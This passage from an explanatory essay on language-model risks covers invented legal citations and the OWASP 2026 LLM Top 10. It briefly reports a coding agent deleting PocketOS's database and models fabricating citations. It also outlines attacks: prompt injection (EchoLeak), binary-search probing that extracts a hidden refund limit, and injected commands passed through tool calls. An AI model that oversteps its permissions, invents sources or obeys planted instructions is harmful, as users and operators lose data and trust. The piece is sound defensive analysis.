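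It is hard to tell whether sanctions work. The rise in cases after *Mata* suggests that a $5,000 fine and considerable embarrassment weren't enough to deter other lawyers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson quote a 2025 ruling in which a federal court in Indiana wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct." Cases began to fall in 2026, when Failla imposed one of the harshest penalties available, but models were also improving, and the quarterly totals don't separate the two effects.

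### Reports and research papers

In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an A$440,000 report to the Australian government. The report contained several errors, and Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce it, according to a news report quoted by Willison. As in the court cases, responsibility fell on whoever had put their name to the work. But a refund only repays the client and doesn't help anyone who had already relied on the report.

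*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) describes an embarrassment similar to Deloitte's. Errors in such reports may be less likely to be discovered than errors in a lawsuit, where an opponent is paid to look for them.

Scientific reviewers seem to miss most invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 references to works that don't exist. Checks by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. This estimate is much larger than Charlotin's count, but it covers references rather than rulings, and an invented reference in a long list often matters less than an invented precedent.

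Judges can make mistakes too. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a US senator criticized two judges for publishing faulty rulings. An error in a ruling is especially bad because a lawyer who checks whether the ruling exists will find that it does.

### Better models and less checking

Charlotin thinks hallucinations are mostly a technical issue. If he is right, the problem could shrink as models improve and more of them check their sources before answering, even if no one becomes more careful.

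The evidence for this is mixed, and much of it is old. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 then did worse, with 6.57% of its citations invented or wrong. The models averaged roughly ten citations per document, so if errors are independent, about half of GPT-5.1's documents would contain at least one invented or wrong citation.

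Commercial legal tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time when Magesh (2025) tested them in *Hallucination-Free?*, according to UNC Law Library's summary. These rates count misleading answers as well as invented cases, so they aren't comparable with the 6.57%. Charlotin has also tracked how such tools are marketed. Most vendors overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

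Even a real improvement can be partly wasted if people respond by checking less. If a share e of a model's citations is wrong, and the lawyer's checks catch a share c of those, then

share of citations that are wrong when filed = e × (1 − c).

Suppose the share of citations the tool gets wrong (e) falls from 6% to 1%, but lawyers come to trust the tool and the share they check (c) falls from 90% to 20%. The share of wrong citations in filings would rise from 0.6% to 0.8%. These numbers are hypothetical, and checking would have to fall a long way to cancel such a large improvement. But a lawyer who has looked up 200 citations and found them all correct has little reason to look up the next one.

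The incentive to check citations also falls with the error rate. Checking a citation costs $25 if it takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. When 6.57% of citations are wrong, checking is worthwhile if an error the lawyer misses would cost them more than about $380 on average, including cases where nobody notices. When 0.1% are wrong, the threshold rises to $25,000. A $2,500 fine may therefore be enough to justify checking a poor model's citations but far too small to justify checking a good one's, though lawyers also have their reputations and their clients' cases to consider.

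The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. The quickest check is to look up the case by name, which exposes invented cases. But when the case is real, finding it makes a false description of it look more trustworthy. This check will become much less useful if models stop inventing cases before they stop misdescribing them.

None of this applies to people who wouldn't have checked the citations anyway. For them, fewer errors from the model mean fewer errors in court. Many people without lawyers are in this group because they rely on free chatbots and can't afford legal databases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson want courts to make all decisions free to read. They point to Canada, where a free national database lets courts reasonably expect anyone to confirm that a case exists.

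A law firm can test whether its reviewers still check citations by putting a few false ones into internal drafts, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before anything is filed. This would measure c directly and give reviewers a reason to keep checking even after the model has stopped making most of its mistakes.

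## The remaining risks on the OWASP list

Invented citations fall under misinformation on OWASP's list of ten risks. The list also includes prompt injection, which made EchoLeak possible; excessive agency, which let a coding agent delete PocketOS's database; and data poisoning. The other six entries are less well known, and several leave little or no trace in a message.

### How OWASP made the 2026 list

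On 3 August OWASP (2026) published the third edition of the list. The earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of people who build, attack and defend these applications. This time OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort by type of risk.

The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders worried that one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people.

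A smaller study provides a second set of data to compare with the ranking. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of 100 security advisories (public notices of software flaws) from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They sorted the advisories by hand into the categories of OWASP's 2025 list.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Advisories out of 100 (Shifat and colleagues) |
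|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 44 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | 17 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 12 |

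The last column adds up to more than 100 because 37 of the advisories fitted several categories.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked the risks by incidents alone. That ranking would also have moved misinformation from near the bottom, where practitioners put it, to near the top.

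OWASP thinks the count for prompt injection is low because companies work so hard to stop it that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is plausible, but a high count would have seemed an equally good reason to rank prompt injection first, so the explanation doesn't help much in estimating how common these attacks are.

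Labelling may explain some of the gap. A planted instruction usually causes harm through another weakness, such as a tool with too many permissions. Of the 18 prompt injection advisories in Shifat and colleagues' sample, 13 also involved excessive agency or unsafe handling of the model's output. If a database gives each incident only one label, many injections will be filed under a different risk. Others will never reach a database, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak sees little sign of it.

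Misinformation is easier to count because someone often discovers the wrong answer later. Charlotin's collection of court cases had 2,334 entries in November, over a third as many as the 6,639 incidents OWASP sorted. Including or omitting a collection that large could change a ranking considerably.

The GitHub sample contains no misinformation. Advisories mostly tell people to install a fixed version of software, and nobody can release a fix for one wrong answer. OWASP's misinformation incidents therefore probably came mainly from the AI-harm database.

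*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend, concludes from OWASP's record that the most expensive failures have no attacker. A count of failures can't support that, because it gives a lawyer's $2,500 fine the same weight as the theft of a customer database.

### What incident counts leave out

An incident enters a public record only if somebody notices it and then reports it. If N incidents happen, people notice a share s of them, and they report a share r of the ones they notice, then

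recorded incidents = N × s × r.

Two risks could each cause 1,000 incidents a year but have very different numbers of recorded incidents. If people noticed half of the first risk's incidents and reported 80% of those, the record would show 400. If they noticed 5% of the second risk's incidents and reported 20% of those, the record would show 10, and the first risk would look 40 times as common.

Risks that leave no evidence in a message tend to have a low s, since nobody can find them by reading chat logs. Reporting also varies. The maintainer of a public library has to announce a flaw so that users will update, but a company whose assistant showed salaries to the wrong employee can often fix the problem quietly. A small number of incidents is therefore weak evidence that a hard-to-see risk is rare. Even if every incident were detected and reported, finding no cases of a risk in a sample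 of 100 would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public index, includes newly found flaws and laboratory demonstrations, and one of its sources is a testing tool that contributes one entry for each type of attack it can simulate. A round-up by OWASP (2025) also mixes real exploits with research, so an entry in either source may show only that an attack is possible, not that it has harmed anyone.

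Counts are still useful for showing that a failure happens outside laboratories, and for tracking a risk over time if the source keeps the same rules.

### Sensitive information disclosure

Some secrets have a format that a program can recognise. GitHub's access tokens start with one of a few fixed prefixes. Payment card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and only about one in ten random numbers would end in the correct one. A classifier that reads the response can catch most of these secrets before the user sees them. It will also flag the dummy card numbers that payment companies publish for testing, but an operator can exempt those.

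Other information is sensitive only when the wrong person receives it. A nurse might ask a hospital's AI assistant what medication a patient is taking because she is about to treat him. A colleague on another ward might ask the same question because the patient is his neighbour. The two exchanges are identical, and blocking both would keep the nurse from getting information she needs for treatment.

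The records system can decide this better because it can check who is asking before it gives the model anything. This works only if the assistant uses the employee's own access rights instead of a master account. A planted instruction can then expose only what that employee could already open. Dave Hayes, a software executive, told ReversingLabs that narrow enough access can turn "a breach into a log entry".

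Hospitals often give staff broad access so they can cover for each other, which may let the curious colleague pass the check. The hospital might still catch him if someone reviews the log of who opened which record.

In its summary of the 2026 list, the AI testing company Respan includes response times among the ways information can leak. Services often store earlier work and reuse it when someone sends the same text again. If customers share that store, a competitor could send a question, notice that the answer came back unusually fast, and infer that somebody had already asked it. A classifier that reads only the text can't detect this leak, but giving each customer a separate store prevents it.

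### Supply chain

An application built on a language model also depends on software libraries, model files and datasets made by other people. According to a Claw Times summary of an OWASP round-up, a supply chain compromise affected AI research labs in early 2026. It involved LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many models, and Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data.

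Two companies can run the same chatbot and exchange the same messages with their users even though one has installed a tampered library. The malicious code can copy the company's passwords as soon as the program starts, before anyone has typed a prompt. The total variation distance between the two companies' messages is then zero. Attackers often give malicious packages misspelled names, and a classifier might flag a coding agent's command to install one, but the name gives no clue when the correct package has been tampered with.

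A company can instead record a cryptographic fingerprint of every file it approves and refuse any file that doesn't match. This stops someone from swapping the file later, but it doesn't help if the file was malicious when the company approved it. Waiting a week before installing new versions gives other people time to discover a malicious file, though it delays urgent fixes.

The company also needs to know what it has installed. Mend, which sells a product that lists a company's AI components, says very few large companies have a reliable list of theirs.

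Many of the flaws are ordinary, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding error specific to language models. One advisory concerned vLLM, a program for running models, which rebuilt stored data unsafely. This kind of error can let an attacker run code, and the usual fix is to install a corrected version.

### Unbounded consumption

A length filter stops oversized prompts, but a short request can also be expensive if it sets off a long chain of reasoning or makes an agent call its tools repeatedly. The security researcher Eilon Cohen told ReversingLabs that one request can become "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". The same request can come from a customer with a hard problem or from someone who wants to run up the bill.

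Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve this. At a limit of one request a second, an attacker could add $86 a day to the bill if each request cost a tenth of a cent, or $43,200 if each cost 50 cents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 2026 entry therefore recommends spending caps and limits on how much text the model processes.

An agent can also run up a large bill without an attacker, for example by retrying a step that always fails. A cap on the number of steps or tool calls stops the agent even if nobody knows what went wrong.

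Caps need to apply to each user as well as to the whole service. Otherwise, someone with a stolen key could spend the month's budget in an afternoon, and the cap would shut out everyone else. These checks should also run before any classifier that is a language model, because running the classifier on a flood of requests adds to the cost.

This entry also covers copying a model through its answers, but limiting each account's usage does little against someone with thousands of accounts.

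### Hidden context exposure

Hidden context is everything an application puts into the model's input without showing it to the user, such as the operator's instructions (the system prompt), tool descriptions and company policies. The entry in the 2025 list covered only the system prompt.

An operator can give a filter a copy of the hidden text and have it block any answer that repeats a long passage of it. This catches the simplest leaks but can miss a translation or a summary.

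A user can also learn a secret that no single answer contains. Suppose an online shop tells its assistant to approve refunds of up to $340 without asking a manager. A fraudster asks whether the assistant can approve a $500 refund, then $250, then $375, halving the range each time. If the limit is a whole number of dollars below $1,000, ten questions are enough to find it. An honest customer might ask any one of those questions and get the same answer.

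OWASP advises developers to assume that people can discover hidden context. Invicti quotes its advice that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". SC Media adds that developers shouldn't store passwords there or rely on hidden instructions alone to enforce a policy. In the shop's case, the payment system should enforce the $340 limit, whatever the assistant has promised. It should also count each customer's refunds, since a fraudster who knows the limit can keep asking for $339.

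Keeping the context private still has some value. Descriptions of an assistant's tools, for example, can help an attacker write a better prompt injection.

### Vector and embedding weaknesses

Many assistants look up documents by meaning. A program turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents what the passage is about, and stores it in a vector database. When a user asks a question, the program turns the question into an embedding too and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

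A software company might keep two law firms' documents in the same database. If a lawyer at one firm asks about a planned takeover and the closest match to the question is a passage from the other firm's documents, the assistant may summarise it as if it came from the lawyer's own files. A classifier could catch this if the passage names the other firm, but without such a clue, the text doesn't show whose document it came from.

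Removing the other firm's passages after the search leaves a subtler leak. If the program always finds the ten closest passages and the lawyer receives only three, the lawyer can infer that another customer has seven on the same subject. SC Media reports that, according to the new list, attackers can learn about other customers' documents even when the system checks who they are, and this is one way to do it. The program should instead search only the lawyer's own documents. A separate database for each customer is safer still but takes more work to run.

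An attacker who steals embeddings, the numbers that represent a text, can sometimes reconstruct much of the original, so a company should guard them as carefully as the documents.

Shifat and colleagues assigned only one advisory to this category, perhaps partly because of where they looked. A company can mix up its customers' documents by misconfiguring sound software, and that mistake wouldn't normally lead to an advisory.

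### Improper output handling

This risk arises when an application passes a model's output to another program without making it safe first. A chatbot teaching programming might include a short script in its answer. The student can read the script if the chat window displays the answer as plain text, but the student's browser may run it if the window inserts the answer directly into a web page. The answer is the same in both cases, so a classifier that reads only the answer can't tell whether the script will run.

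Escaping is a better remedy than using a classifier to block every answer that contains a script, because coding assistants routinely write scripts. With escaping, the chat window replaces certain characters so that the browser displays the code instead of running it. Web developers have long done this with text typed by people, and it works whether or not anyone recognises the script as malicious.

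The same weakness is more serious when the output goes to a program that runs commands. Shifat and colleagues describe two advisories in which an attacker's prompt could influence the details of a tool call, which the software then passed on for execution. For instance, an attacker might get the model to supply a file name with a second command attached. A classifier can recognise many such additions, but the attacker has no command to add to if the tool accepts only names from a fixed list and never builds a command from the model's text.

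The 2026 entry also covers chat windows that automatically load images from addresses in an answer, which is how EchoLeak sent data out, according to Invicti. Improper output handling still fell from fifth place to tenth, the largest drop on the list. Invicti attributes this to the growing urgency of the other risks, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the problem has become less dangerous.

### From screening text to limiting actions

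In December, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 contributors. It highlights threats including hijacked agents, misused tools and abused privileges. Many products need both this list and the older one. Invicti explains that the older list is for models used as one component of an application, while the newer one is for models that act, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions.

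In September OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to extend OWASP's guidance to "practical runtime enforcement", or applying rules to an agent while it is working. Steve Wilson, who founded the original list, said that people securing AI should assume it "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do.

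OWASP still sees a use for screening text, and Real Python lists guardrails among the measures that the 2026 entries recommend. But the main advice throughout the document is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure that nothing important breaks when someone fools it.

Some companies that promote this approach profit from it. WitnessAI, which praised the standard in OWASP's announcement, sells AI security products and had just become a sponsor. The case for limiting actions is still strong, because a token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS and a closed network would have contained the test agents.

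Larry Maccherone, who also objected to restricting agents' powers, makes the more serious criticism in ReversingLabs' article that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because it differs each time the agent runs. He argues that companies should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. That works well for mistakes a company can undo. For the others, a company can forbid specific actions, such as deleting a live database, without predicting everything an agent might do.

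Rules are harder to write for actions that are usually fine. A policy can limit an assistant to 20 customer emails an hour, but somebody still has to decide which customers should receive which files.
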